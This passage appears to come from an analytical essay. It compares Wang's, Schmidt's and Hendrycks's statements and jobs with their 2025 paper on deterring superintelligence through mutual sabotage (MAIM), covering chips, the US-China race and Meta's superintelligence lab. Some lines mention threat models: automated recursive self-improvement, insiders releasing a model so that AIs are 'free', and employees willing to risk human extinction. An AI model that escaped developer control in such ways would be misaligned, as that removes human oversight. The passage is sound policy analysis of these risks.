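Wang and Hendrycks drew different lessons from the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI. Wang told Trump that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and concluded that the United States had to spend more. Hendrycks concluded that the United States couldn't count on winning a race to superintelligence. A government could follow both pieces of advice if it spent the money on using AI and not on a bid for dominance.

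Wang didn't always observe that distinction. In Doha in February, he described AI as a contest the United States must win against China, according to TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025). In May, two months after the paper came out, he said in CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025) that AI might have "some winner-take-all sort of dynamic", because systems that improve quickly compound their advantage. If that is true of ordinary AI, the competition the paper recommends could produce the overwhelming lead that its strategy is meant to prevent. The paper assumes that rivals can compete hard in chips, drones and adoption without either one gaining such a lead.

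Wang also disagreed with his co-authors about chips. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between a model's computing power and its scores on standard tests, and they treat chips as the AI equivalent of uranium. Wang told his audience that computing power was only one of three factors, along with algorithms and data. He cited Chinese models that he thought matched American ones with far fewer resources, and a Huawei system that had roughly twice the computing power of Nvidia's leading system but used five times as much electricity. If he is right, countries will learn less about a rival's progress from tracking chips than his co-authors assume, which makes it harder to decide when sabotage is justified.

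Wang's next job is the hardest thing to reconcile with the paper. He had written with Hendrycks and Schmidt that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence were already under way. Three months later, in June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired him as chief AI officer and head of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which put him in charge of such a project.

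Wang could answer that the paper opposes a state's bid for a monopoly and assumes that companies will go on competing. But a foreign government that felt threatened by a project wouldn't care who owned the data centre. Wang's job at Meta therefore doesn't contradict the paper as long as Meta avoids a fully automated recursion, but it would if Meta started one on its own. Hendrycks's view of companies implies that who was in charge would make little difference.

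### Schmidt on competition and superintelligence

Schmidt had argued for American leadership in AI long before he signed the paper. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 final report urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. In April 2025, he and Wang testified to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Schmidt asked for much more electricity for AI and warned that world power might shift if China reached superintelligence first.

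That warning is compatible with MAIM, which is meant to stop China as well as the United States. But members of Congress who heard it alongside a request for more power plants could easily have taken it as a reason to race. The paper's position that neither country should get there alone is harder to turn into specific spending.

By August, Schmidt was warning against the race more directly. In a *New York Times* essay with Selina Xu, he argued that Silicon Valley's fixation on superhuman AI was distracting Americans from useful applications, while China was putting AI to work. This argument is close to Luong's account of Chinese strategy and to the competitiveness chapter. Throughout the year, Schmidt wanted the United States ahead of China, and he mostly described being ahead in terms of energy, chips and the use of AI.

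### Hendrycks in 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks has stayed closest to the paper's position. In a March 2025 interview reported by The Washington Times (2025), he warned of a new technological Cold War. The paper compares its approach to the Cold War policy of containment, but he told Frazier and colleagues that he meant "strategic competition" with China that avoided destabilising moves. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja still called deterrence the best option.

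A year later, in *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warned about employees at AI companies who are utilitarians, people who judge actions by the total happiness they produce. He thinks some of them imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. The 2025 paper had raised a related concern about insiders who might release a model because they believe AIs should be free, and it recommended putting off any decision about AI rights.

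The newer warning weakens the case for deterrence, however. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of rational actors, and the exceptions they had in mind were terrorists and small rogue states. Nobody can keep the models away from the researchers who build them. Their government would still fear sabotage by rival states, so it would have to restrain the researchers, and to do that it must know what its own companies are doing. In 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China probably knew more than Washington about what American AI companies were doing. He suggested that companies should at least have to tell the American government whatever they already told foreign governments.
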